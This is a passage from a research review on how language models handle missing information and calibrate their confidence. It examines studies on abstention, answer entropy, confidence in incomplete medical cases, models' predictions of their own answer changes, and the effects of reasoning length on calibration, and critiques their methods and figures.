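| GPT-5-nano | 23.4% | 20.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1% | 48.2% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7% | 65.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2% | 32.5% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 21.7% | 22.8% | 13.6% |

The general instruction about being unsure helped three models and made the other three worse, two of them only slightly. Naming the exact problem helped all six. The models in coronary care also benefited more from a specific hint than from an open-ended instruction. In both cases, however, the researchers had told the models what to look for. A full assessment would also need to count how often models abstain needlessly when the correct option is on the list.

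With the specific instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option for 10.2% of the mathematics questions it could answer, compared with at least 77% in the medical experiment. The subject may account for part of this difference, since GPT-5-mini's rate was 12.8% in mathematics but 42.2% on a smaller set of questions from many fields. The wording probably matters too, because "no option is correct" accurately describes the altered questions and "insufficient information" does not.

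Recognizing that an answer is missing and recognizing that a question cannot be answered may also be separate abilities. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports results for both on a medical test that Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) had used. GPT-5.5 recognized more of the missing answers (67.8%) than of the unanswerable questions (56.2%), but the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano recognized more of the unanswerable questions (25.9%) than of the missing answers (19.1%).

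To test how models respond to missing evidence, researchers have to remove facts from the question itself, as Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) did in *Knowing When to Abstain*. Even then, a model can sometimes answer correctly using facts from its training data. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) therefore judges whether evidence is sufficient for a given model by how often that model answers correctly with it.

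## Whether models register missing information

An instruction to reason about missing data can help only if the model can detect the gap and judge how much it matters. Testing this requires removing information and comparing the model's answers with and without it. Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the correct option from exam questions but left the evidence in place. Three other studies from 2026 withheld the evidence. The researchers chose what to withhold, so its absence carried no information about the answer, unlike the absence of a lactate test that a doctor decided against. The right response was to become less certain wherever the missing information mattered.

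### Agreement and entropy in repeated answers

Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, gave GPT-4o-mini questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions paired with paragraphs that contain the answers. He used 400 paragraphs with one question each, and supplied the whole paragraph, its first 50%, 30% or 10%, or nothing. For each version he collected ten separate answers of one to three words.

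In multiple imputation, a statistician fills in a missing value several times, and the spread of the results shows how much uncertainty the gap causes. Van Buuren applies this idea to language models by treating each answer as one imputation. If the model handles gaps properly, its answers should vary more as the paragraph gets shorter.

He measured the variation in two ways. Agreement, which he calls confidence, is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one. Entropy also depends on how the other answers are spread. If pₖ is the share of answer k,

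H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose the question asks when a factory opened.

| Ten answers | Agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1912 ten times | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1912 five times, 1914 five times | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1912 five times, five other years once each | 0.5 | 1.50 |

Agreement is the same in the last two rows, although the answers narrow the date to two years in one row and are scattered in the other.

Van Buuren singled out 148 questions that the model needed the paragraph to answer. Without any text, its accuracy on them was 0.05, but agreement was still 0.52. He concludes that agreement stays high when accuracy collapses, and that entropy tracks the loss much better.

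His selection rules explain part of this contrast. He required an entropy of at most 0.05 with the full paragraph. A single different answer among ten already gives 0.33, so all ten had to match. He also required accuracy to be at least 0.6 higher with the paragraph than without it. Under these rules, accuracy and agreement both started at 1.0, and accuracy without the text could not exceed 0.4. Agreement therefore fell by almost half, which is considerable but far too little to match the loss of accuracy. The rules also required an entropy of at least 0.5 without the text, so entropy had to rise for every selected question.

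The sampling method probably raised agreement too. Van Buuren used a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely answers appear more often than they would under the model's own probabilities. If a single-token answer has a probability of 40% and six others have 10% each, the first appears about 55% of the time at this temperature.

The full sample of 400 questions avoids the selection problem. When the model saw the first half of the paragraph, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy between questions and agreement explained 19%. With the first tenth, the figures were 25% and 21%. Entropy explained more at every length, but only by a few percentage points, and neither measure explained most of the variation.

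Both measures fail when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. One question was what AFC stands for in a paragraph about American football. Without the paragraph, GPT-4o-mini consistently chose the Asian Football Confederation instead of the American Football Conference. The abbreviation can mean either, but the repeated answers didn't show that. Van Buuren found 41 questions where the model was always right with the text and consistently wrong without it. On another 54, it was right with and without the text, probably because it knew the answer from training. Across these two groups, a unanimous answer without the text was wrong 43% of the time.

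Van Buuren also proposes measuring how much a text helped by the fraction by which it reduces entropy compared with having no text. The full paragraph removed about 81% of the entropy. A user can calculate this without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show how much information is still missing. Half a paragraph could remove all of the entropy by leading the model to give the same wrong answer ten times.

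He did not ask GPT-4o-mini to state a probability, so his results don't show whether it would have stated a lower one as the text got shorter. Entropy isn't a probability, so checking its calibration would first require measuring, on other questions, how often answers with a given entropy are right.

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) added clues turn by turn and checked whether confidence rose. Confidence was generally poorly calibrated at any given stage. Agreement among samples was comparatively well calibrated, but it often rose only weakly with the number of clues while the question was still underspecified. An estimate of the probability that the clues so far were sufficient usually rose more consistently. Asking directly whether the information is sufficient may therefore reveal more about a gap than sampling repeated answers, at least when the information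 arrives in steps.

### Stated confidence when a case is incomplete

Nazzal (2026) did use stated confidence in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*. He gave GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, 45 invented descriptions of older patients with memory or thinking problems. For each patient, the model chose between Alzheimer-type disease and cognitive impairment caused by depression, rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and stated whether it needed more information.

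The cases covered five levels of evidence, from strongly favoring Alzheimer's to strongly favoring depression. Each level had three clear cases, three with conflicting signs, and three that lacked useful information, such as a relative's account or cognitive test results. Each case appeared in three formats, for a total of 135 trials: lettered options with Alzheimer's first, lettered options with depression first, and named options without letters.

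In a regression that adjusted for the strength of the evidence and the format, missing information lowered confidence by 4.8 points (standard error 1.1), while conflicting information lowered it by only 0.1 points. Using named options lowered it by 3.2 points, about two thirds as much as missing information did, although the format is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

The unadjusted differences are larger. Across all five levels, confidence averaged about 10 points lower in incomplete cases than in clear ones, and 4 to 5 points lower in conflicting cases. The regression probably gives smaller effects because it adjusts separately for the overall strength of the evidence, which also falls when a telling symptom is removed or a contradictory one is added. Its estimate for conflicting information therefore means only that conflict had no effect beyond weakening the evidence.

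Whether the drop was appropriate depends on how much accuracy fell. The table leaves out the cases with evenly balanced evidence, which have no correct answer.

| Information | Average confidence | Correct answers | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84% | 36 of 36 (100%) | −16 points |
| Missing | 73% | 34 of 36 (94%) | −21 points |
| Conflicting | 78% | 31 of 36 (86%) | −8 points |

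When information was missing, the model's confidence fell by 11 points and its accuracy by 6. The model was already underconfident on the clear cases, so the larger fall in confidence made its calibration slightly worse. But the 6-point fall in accuracy comes from two wrong answers, and the 36 trials cover only 12 different cases, so the true fall in accuracy could easily be as large as the fall in confidence.

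The conflicting cases look better calibrated only because overconfidence in one group offsets underconfidence in the rest. In that group, the evidence moderately favored Alzheimer's but also included signs of depression. The model was right in 4 of 9 of these trials, with an average confidence of 73%, and got every other conflicting case right. Confidence should have fallen most in this group, yet it was higher than the 69% for the corresponding cases with missing information, where the model was right in 7 of 9 trials.

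The model correctly judged whether it needed more information in all 45 trials with missing information, 39 of the 45 clear trials and 29 of the 45 conflicting trials. It evidently recognized incomplete cases, but some may have been easy to spot because Nazzal built his cases from a list that included cues about missing information. A sentence stating that no relative was available, for example, would work much like a "Not measured" line in a hospital record.

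Nazzal also tested four other OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 was right on all 108 trials that had a correct answer, but its average confidence was 79%. Its confidence varied with the quality of the information even though its accuracy did not. Because it made no errors on these trials, any instruction that lowered its confidence further would worsen its calibration. The study does not compare such instructions, so it shows that a model can respond to missing information without being told to, but not whether reasoning would improve the response.

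### Predicting what a missing input would change

Noticing that information is missing is easier than judging what would fill the gap. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested the harder task on ten vision-language models, which accept both images and text. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, four from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family and four from Google's Gemma 4 family.

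In one task, a model reads a film's plot summary and names its genres. The researchers tell it that there is also a poster it hasn't seen. In the same response, the model predicts which genres it would name if it also saw the poster, and chooses the label SUFFICIENT if the summary settles the answer or INSUFFICIENT if the poster would change it. The researchers then give the model both the summary and the poster in a new prompt that asks only for the genres.

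The predicted change rate is the share of cases in which the answer the model expects to give with the poster differs from its current answer. The actual change rate is the share in which its answer with the poster does differ. The gap is the actual rate minus the predicted rate. These measures concern only whether the model predicts its own behavior, regardless of whether either answer is correct.

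The other tasks follow the same procedure, and each runs in both directions, with either input missing. In one, the model classifies a function as even, odd or neither, from a formula or a graph. In another, it computes the maximum flow through a network, from a table of capacities or a drawing. The last has 55 questions about driving scenes, with six camera images split into two sets of three. The table gives medians across models and directions.

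| Task | Predicted change | Actual change | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 58.1 points |
| Even or odd functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 6.3 points |
| Maximum flow | 0.0% | 34.4% | 34.4 points |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 23.6 points |

Actual change exceeded predicted change in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and direction. In the other two, the missing input changed no answers.

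Javadov and colleagues show individual models' change rates only in charts, but their accuracy figures for the network task imply a minimum change rate for each model. An answer that goes from wrong to right must have changed, so if accuracy rises by 20 points, at least 20% of the answers changed. The table covers the case where the model first sees only the drawing.

| Model | Correct with drawing only | Correct with both inputs | Minimum share of changed answers |
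|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 54.7% | 91.4% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 33.6% | 59.4% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 71.9% | 99.2% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 64.1% | 98.4% | 34.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 16.4% | 71.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 30.5% | 85.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 64.1% | 97.7% | 33.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.2% | 97.7% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.0% | 95.3% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.0% |

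These figures count unreadable answers as wrong, which could inflate the minimum somewhat, mainly for Qwen3.5 9B. Some of GPT-5.6 Terra's answers may have changed even though its figure is zero, because equal numbers could have gone from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

No model predicted a change for more than 0.8% of the network problems, but most read the drawing badly and did much better with the table. The models were right only in the sense that the drawing and the table contain the same information. They overestimated their ability to use the drawing, and a model can similarly overestimate how well it can judge a patient from the values in the patient's record.

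### How much of the gap is instability

Answers can also change because the prompt changes, even when the inputs stay the same. For the eight Qwen and Gemma models, switching between the prompt that asks for a prediction and the one that asks only for an answer changed a median of 60% of the film answers when the model had one input. Supplying the missing input changed 72%. On the driving questions, the figures were 19% and 29%.

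Javadov and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the answer-only prompt on both sides. The actual change rate was then 61% for films and 26% for driving scenes, still far above the predicted rates of 9% and 1%. This check removes the effect of the different prompts. However, a model whose answers are that sensitive to wording might also change them after seeing an irrelevant image. Supplying the poster of a different film would show how often that happens.

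The scoring of film genres makes the answers look less stable, because adding or dropping one genre counts as a change. The loosest rule the researchers tried counts two lists as the same answer if they share at least half of all the genres named in either. Under this rule, actual change fell to 22% and predicted change to 0.4%. The models still underestimated the effect of the missing input, but most of the changes were partial.

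The wording of the prompt also lowered the predictions. One sentence told the model to repeat its genres if the poster would not change them, and called this "the expected answer whenever the poster image would add nothing". Removing that sentence raised the median predicted change for films from 10% to 32% in Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the two models in this test. The actual rate of change was 69%, so the sentence accounted for more than a third of the gap between predicted and actual change. Removing it did not affect the median predictions on the other three tasks.

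### Whether the sufficiency label picks out the right cases

A model could predict the right overall rate of change but be wrong about which answers would change. The sufficiency label can be used to check individual cases. Suppose 70 of 100 film answers change when the poster is provided, and the model labeled 12 of the 100 INSUFFICIENT, of which 9 change. The label's precision is 9 of 12, or 75%, and its recall is 9 of 70, or 13%.

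These invented figures are close to the medians for film genres, where the models labeled 11.6% of answers INSUFFICIENT, with a precision of 77.6% and a recall of 13.9%. Javadov and colleagues describe the label as precise but rarely used. Labels placed at random would reach a precision of about 70% for films, so the models did only slightly better than chance on this measure. In the example, 61 of the 88 answers labeled SUFFICIENT (69%) also change, so the label hardly separates answers that depend on the missing input from those that don't.

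Results were better on the driving questions, where median precision was 100%, compared with about 29% for random labels, and recall was 58.6%. These figures are rough because there were only 55 questions, but they show that some models can detect when the camera images they need are missing. Median recall was zero on both mathematical tasks.

In another part of the experiment, the models saw all six camera images and stated what they would have answered from each set of three alone. The researchers used these statements to infer which set each model credited for its answer. In 283 of the 291 cases where a model credited exactly one set, that set contained the relevant view, according to the benchmark's annotations. Models differed mainly in how often they credited only that set: Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 83% of the questions, Gemma 4 31B for 81%, GPT-5.6 Terra for 65% and Qwen3.5 9B for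 15%. Models seem to identify the important evidence much more easily when they have it than when it is missing.

The main tests ran with the models' reasoning mode switched off. Javadov and colleagues repeated them with reasoning for the two smallest Gemma models, and across all tasks the median gap hardly moved, from 42.1 to 40.9 points. The label responded more when a model had the poster but not the plot summary:

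| | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled INSUFFICIENT, without → with reasoning | 5.9% → 56.7% | 15.2% → 39.3% |
| Recall, without → with reasoning | 6.2% → 58.1% | 16.5% → 40.4% |
| Predicted change with reasoning | 45.5% | 11.9% |
| Actual change with reasoning | 92.5% | 83.6% |

Precision stayed about the same and was again close to the actual change rate, which is the precision random labels would achieve. Reasoning therefore made these models label a poster insufficient more often, which is usually correct, but it didn't make them noticeably better at identifying the films for which the poster was enough. Similarly, in the Columbia results, an instruction could move all the forecasts in a helpful direction without improving judgments about individual patients.

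### Trusting a written account of a gap

The film and network results are a reason to doubt a model when it writes that a missing lactate result probably would not change its estimate. A statement that the missing result does matter may deserve more trust, as on the driving questions, but its value depends on how often it would be true anyway. A confident explanation can also make the estimate worse if the model writes it before giving a probability, because the model then relies on text that wrongly treats the record as sufficient.

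Text-only models have similar difficulties. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models how an input, such as the floor area of a house, would have to change to alter their prediction, and found their answers unreliable. Models also don't seem to have special insight into their own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models given records of their own past behavior predicted how they would behave in tests with a correlation of 0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same records, predicted those models' behavior with a correlation of 0.28.

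Training can improve such predictions. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used results from prompt-editing experiments to train models to predict how edits would change their own answers. The trained models were also substantially better than the original model at judging whether removing a hint from the prompt would change their answer. An instruction to reason about missing data does not show the model how its answers change, so the model cannot learn that its earlier accounts were wrong.

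Researchers could apply the method of Javadov and colleagues to hospital records. They would take patients who had a lactate test, hide the result, and have the model predict how its estimate would change if the result were high or normal. Then they would restore the real result and compare the predicted change with the actual change. This would show whether the model can predict how much its estimate depends on lactate. It would not show whether the model can interpret a doctor's decision to skip the test, because all of these patients had the test.

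## What longer reasoning does to confidence

Telling a model to reason about missing tests also makes its reasoning longer, so some of the instruction's effects in the Columbia studies may have little to do with missing data.

Several groups have measured how reasoning in general affects calibration. Most tested a model's confidence in an answer, not its forecast of an event such as death, so their results only partly apply here.

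### Asking for more reasoning

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) varied the length of a model's reasoning by changing the prompt, which is also how an instruction about missing data changes it. They wrote 47 trick questions. One was how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-meter wall if it gains 3 meters each day and slips back 2 each night. The answer is 8, because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day before it can slip. They prompted Llama 3.1 8B to answer directly, to reason in two or three sentences, to write a structured solution, or to try several approaches and check its work. In a follow-up message, they asked how confident it was in its answer.

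| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Published ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Structured solution | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Several approaches | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

All four published values in the last column are impossible, because each is smaller than the difference between average confidence and accuracy. They therefore cannot support Hiremath and Hiremath's conclusion that a little reasoning harms calibration and a lot improves it. The difference between average confidence and accuracy halved from the shortest to the longest reasoning, which contradicts the claim in the paper's subtitle that reasoning induces overconfidence.

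Confidence was already so high that it could rise only three points, while accuracy rose 28. Calibration improved because the model got more answers right, but it was still about as confident in its wrong answers as before. The comparison is rough because only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence, and these may have come from different questions under each prompt.

Longer reasoning can improve a forecast of death less than it can improve an answer to a trick question, because a patient's record does not contain enough information to determine whether the patient will die. Any confidence the reasoning adds to the forecast is therefore more likely to be unjustified.

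### How the measure of confidence changes the result

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) tested four models that accept both images and text: Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3-VL 32B. The models answered questions with and without an instruction to reason first. The questions came from OK-VQA (general knowledge about a picture), MathVista (mathematics problems with figures), MMMU-Pro (expert-level exam questions) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (naming an animal's breed).

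The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the tokens in the answer, by the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when they asked the model whether its answer was right, and, like van Buuren, by the agreement among ten answers. The table shows each measure's ECE, averaged over the 16 combinations of model and collection.

| Measure of confidence | ECE without reasoning | ECE with reasoning | Combinations that improved |
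|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.25 | 0.32 | 3 of 16 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.34 | 0.33 | 10 of 16 |
| Agreement among ten answers | 0.34 | 0.24 | 16 of 16 |

The same models on the same questions thus became worse calibrated by one measure and better by another. Suppose, for example, that a model reasons through a question ten times and concludes A in six runs and B in four. Each run's reasoning ends by stating its conclusion, so the model is almost certain to repeat it as the answer. The token probability is then 99% in every run, while agreement between runs is 60%. If the most common answer is correct on about 60% of such questions, agreement is well calibrated and the token probability is far too high.

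Without reasoning, the model chooses between A and B when it answers, and might give them probabilities of 60% and 40%. Reasoning moves that choice earlier in the text. The uncertainty remains, but one can see it only by running the model several times.

Higher accuracy also improved the calibration of agreement. On MMMU-Pro, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 8B's most common answer rose from 38.5% to 48.0% with reasoning. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average agreement fell from about 91% to 82%, and both changes narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy.

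The "yes" measure is closest to a verbalized probability, although it still comes from token probabilities. With reasoning, its calibration improved in all eight combinations involving mathematics or exam questions and worsened in all four involving OK-VQA. These changes mostly matched the changes in accuracy, as with Llama's trick questions. Reasoning lowered accuracy on OK-VQA by 3 to 11 points for every model. On the mathematics and exam questions, it raised accuracy by about 7 points or more in five combinations and barely changed it in the other three.

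The written percentages in the Columbia studies share features with more than one of these measures. The model reasons once before writing each percentage, so the percentage can't reflect conclusions the model would have reached in other runs. But the model can still write a 30% risk of death after concluding that the patient will probably survive. Combining five answers per patient, as the second study did, can also capture some of the disagreement between runs.

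### More effort with the same prompt

Many newer models reason before they answer and have a setting for reasoning effort, so users can lengthen the reasoning without rewording the question.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the reasoning effort of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave a confidence between 0 and 100 with each answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE got worse. A model can work out the answer to a physics problem by reasoning, but it can't easily recover a fact it never learned. A missing lactate result resembles the obscure fact, because reasoning can't reveal its value.

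The researchers also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of effort. Average confidence in those wrong answers rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Any forecaster looks overconfident on questions selected because it got them wrong, so the level of confidence there means little. The increase is still informative, because the answers stayed wrong.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit from more reasoning effort. Bayesian elicitation means asking an expert for a probability distribution over an unknown quantity. In this study, nine reasoning models from four companies took the expert's place and answered 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. For each question, the models gave an estimate and an interval that should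 contain the true value with 95% probability.

Only 9% to 44% of the intervals contained the true value, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Across all nine models, more effort made the intervals wider relative to the estimates but had no significant effect on this share (p = 0.25). Two models that don't reason before answering were about as overconfident. A statistical correction applied afterwards made the intervals two to five times as wide and brought the share close to 95% in most cases.

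Results varied by model. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% of the true value at low effort to 37% at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%. At low effort, DeepSeek-Reasoner ran out of tokens before answering 89% of the questions, and the few it did answer were probably easier, so the rise in its median error from 6% to 24% may not mean that it got worse with more effort.

On questions from a US health survey, the models' estimates were too low, with a median of 18.0% against a true median of 40.3%. The forecasts of death in the Columbia studies were probably far too high. If longer reasoning pushed estimates upward, it would improve the survey estimates and worsen the forecasts, even if the reasoning was equally good in both.

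### Looking for flaws in the reasoning

Mei and colleagues also tested whether models could correct their confidence by examining their own reasoning. They gave a fresh copy of the same model the question, the reasoning and the answer, and asked it to state how likely the answer was to be right, without letting it change the answer. They tried three prompts on GPQA, SimpleQA and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning). A neutral prompt told the model to think about the reasoning. A second told it to "identify the flaws" in the reasoning, and a third did the same but left out the confidence the first copy had stated.

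The exercise improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, mostly when the prompt asked for flaws and most clearly on SimpleQA. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's calibration worse, especially on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. Claude became more confident, and the share of its answers with a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. It had less to gain because it had been the best calibrated model overall, but that doesn't explain the rise in confidence. Perhaps the fluency of its reasoning contributed. The researchers excluded Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from this part because it gave too little support for analyzing its reasoning.

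The neutral prompt also requires a second round of reasoning, but averaged over the three models, it slightly worsened ECE, while both requests for flaws improved it. The improvement therefore came from what the prompt asked for rather than from extra reasoning alone. However, asking for "the flaws" implies that there are some, which could lower confidence in good and bad answers alike. On StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate, the prompt without the earlier confidence made calibration slightly worse.

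Telling these models to think step by step hardly affected their calibration, because they already do so. An instruction to consider missing data may likewise add proportionally less reasoning in a model such as GPT-5 than in one that would otherwise answer almost immediately. The first Columbia study included both kinds of model, which is another reason to be careful with its comparison of model sizes.

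### Committing to an answer

One explanation for misplaced confidence is that a model settles on an answer while it reasons and then treats its own text as evidence. Welch and colleagues tested this on 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL 8B had mentioned its answer in the reasoning. They replaced every mention with a blank and recalculated the probability of the same answer. As a control, they blanked out an equal number of random tokens. They then scored how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

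| Text before the answer | Separation of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 |
| Full reasoning | 0.141 |
| Reasoning with the answer blanked out | 0.475 |
| Reasoning with random tokens blanked out | 0.210 |

Removing the answer from the reasoning recovered almost all of the lost separation, while removing random tokens recovered little. This is strong evidence that stating the answer in the reasoning inflates the token probability. The results were less clear on MathVista, where blanking out random tokens made the separation considerably worse, probably because it broke the calculations.

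Welch and colleagues argue that length is not responsible, because confidence was lower when reasoning was longer. But models tend to write more about hard questions, on which they should be less confident. Comparing different questions therefore can't show how writing more about the same question would affect the model's confidence.

*TRIAGE* reports a similar effect in hospital forecasts. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 14B predicted whether 3,228 patients in MIMIC-III would die in hospital. The study measured their confidence using the token probabilities of the two outcomes. When the models answered immediately, the probability of the outcome they chose ranged from 50% to 100%. When they reasoned first, it was nearly always close to 100%, and for GPT-OSS 120B it never fell below 99.98%. Such a score is practically a yes or no, so a hospital can't use it to decide which patients need attention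 first.

Much of the reasoning ended with a verdict just before the answer, for example that the patient was likely to die. GPT-OSS 120B, which also served as the judge, found such a verdict in 71.7% of its own texts and 44.1% of Qwen's. The models also tended to cite the signs that supported their conclusion and leave out those that pointed the other way, although a patient's record often contains both.

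The written forecasts in coronary care do not seem to have become this extreme. With the open-ended instruction, Gemma's forecasts probably averaged about 54%. At a death rate of 12.5%, giving 99% to slightly more than half of the patients and 1% to the rest would have produced the same average but a log loss of at least 1.9. The actual log loss was 0.788. One-sided reasoning could still have raised the forecasts, since a model that lists worrying signs and omits reassuring ones will overestimate the risk even if its forecasts stay well below 100%.

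### Answers that a model cannot foresee

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain the effect of reasoning without appealing to commitment. They collected 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. In more than 650 tests, they compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. The questions came from two trivia and two mathematics collections.

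Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but became underconfident when they reasoned step by step on mathematics. On grade-school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, even though it made up far less than 100% of the sampled answers.

The proposed reason is that training on text removes errors that a simple adjustment could fix. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. It would predict its training text better if it made that answer a little less likely. It can learn this adjustment only if it can estimate, before it starts writing, how often it would reach that answer. This is easy when the question asks for the capital of France. In a long mathematics problem, the model can't predict which answer its calculation will produce, so it can't make the adjustment.

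Researchers trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, how a model's answers would be distributed. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, calibration was better where the add-on learned to make this prediction more easily.

These results seem to conflict with Welch and colleagues' *The Cost of Reasoning*, in which reasoning always improved the calibration of agreement. But the change may have been in the same direction in both studies, with reasoning probably lowering agreement relative to accuracy. This helped the models in *The Cost of Reasoning*, whose answers had agreed too often, but it made the base models underconfident because their agreement had already roughly matched their accuracy.

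The theory does not apply to the forecasts in the Columbia studies, because it covers models trained only to predict text and the Columbia models have had further training. Nakkiran and colleagues also do not analyze written probabilities.

### Phrases that go with high confidence

In *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases in models' reasoning that could be a source of overconfidence. Nine models reasoned about 21,500 multiple-choice questions. The researchers then added "So, the answer is" after the reasoning and measured the probability the model gave to the option it chose. They used regression to relate this probability to the phrases in the reasoning.

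In a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason, phrases about looking at the options were associated with high confidence, and "really stuck" was associated with low confidence. In a similar Llama model, "wait" and "hmm" were associated with high confidence, although a human reader might take them as signs of doubt. The same phrase was often associated with high confidence in one model and low confidence in another.

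These associations could exist simply because models use certain phrases on questions that are easy for them. The researchers therefore told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, and in another run told it to use them. The table gives ECE, then accuracy.

| Model | Original prompt | Told to avoid the phrases | Told to use the phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen | 0.334 / 62.7% | 0.318 / 63.0% | 0.312 / 61.6% |
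| DeepSeek R1 Llama | 0.245 / 62.0% | 0.079 / 25.1% | 0.267 / 48.8% |
| Qwen3 | 0.198 / 75.9% | 0.166 / 82.6% | 0.167 / 81.5% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 / 51.0% | 0.334 / 55.3% | 0.409 / 49.6% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 / 79.5% | 0.194 / 73.4% | 0.209 / 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS | 0.191 / 78.3% | 0.191 / 79.5% | 0.197 / 79.1% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.121 / 38.2% | 0.146 / 28.2% | 0.148 / 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 / 27.4% | 0.205 / 50.1% | 0.245 / 29.7% |
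| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 / 66.0% | 0.128 / 65.4% | 0.132 / 24.5% |

Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases cause overconfidence and that avoiding them improves calibration without reducing accuracy. Avoiding the phrases lowered ECE in seven models, but using them also lowered it in five, when it should have risen if the phrases caused overconfidence. Only DeepSeek R1 Llama and Phi-4 improved when they avoided the phrases and got worse when they used them. The changes in Phi-4 were tiny, and DeepSeek R1 Llama lost more than half of its accuracy.

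Phi-4 mini provides the strongest evidence for the researchers' claim, since its ECE fell by more than half while its accuracy hardly changed. Qwen3 provides clear evidence against it, because two opposite instructions improved its ECE by almost the same amount. The improvement probably came from something the two prompts had in common. Researchers who tested only the instruction to avoid the phrases would have attributed the whole effect to that instruction.

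### A control of equal length

The same mistake is possible in the missing-data studies. The control prompt suggested earlier for coronary care would guard against it if the model reasoned for just as long about the other aspect of the case. The prompt would have to keep the "Not measured" lines and replace only the step about missing features, for example with one about the patient's heart rate and blood pressure.

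The nearest existing comparison is *TRIAGE*, which added one sentence to a prompt that already asked for reasoning: "Weigh the evidence for survival and for in-hospital death, then decide." It estimated risk as the share of ten answers that predicted death. ECE fell from 0.236 to 0.205 for GPT-OSS 120B and from 0.583 to 0.575 for Qwen3 14B, while AUROC changed by at most 1.5 points. The added sentence doesn't mention missing data, but it changed GPT-OSS 120B's ECE by 0.031, more than the 0.023 by which the open-ended instruction changed Qwen3 14B's in coronary care. The patients and the measure of risk differ, so this shows only that a sentence unrelated to missing data can have an effect of similar size.

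Researchers would have to count the tokens each model writes and adjust the control until the averages match, because even when the instructions are matched word for word, a model may write a paragraph in response to one and a page in response to the other. A hard limit on length would be a poor substitute, as DeepSeek-Reasoner's unanswered questions show.

A step about low blood pressure could also raise a forecast because low blood pressure is dangerous, regardless of how long the reasoning is. Averaging over several topics, some reassuring and some worrying for a given patient, could remove much of this effect.

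The open-ended instruction raised Gemma's ECE by 0.100. If a control with equally long reasoning about other topics raised it by 0.08, only 0.02 of the increase would come from reasoning about the missing data. If the control hardly raised it, nearly all of the increase would come from how the model interprets missing tests. The same control could show whether the length of the reasoning explains why some answers in the first Columbia study had no usable number.

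## Handling missing inputs without relying on instructed reasoning

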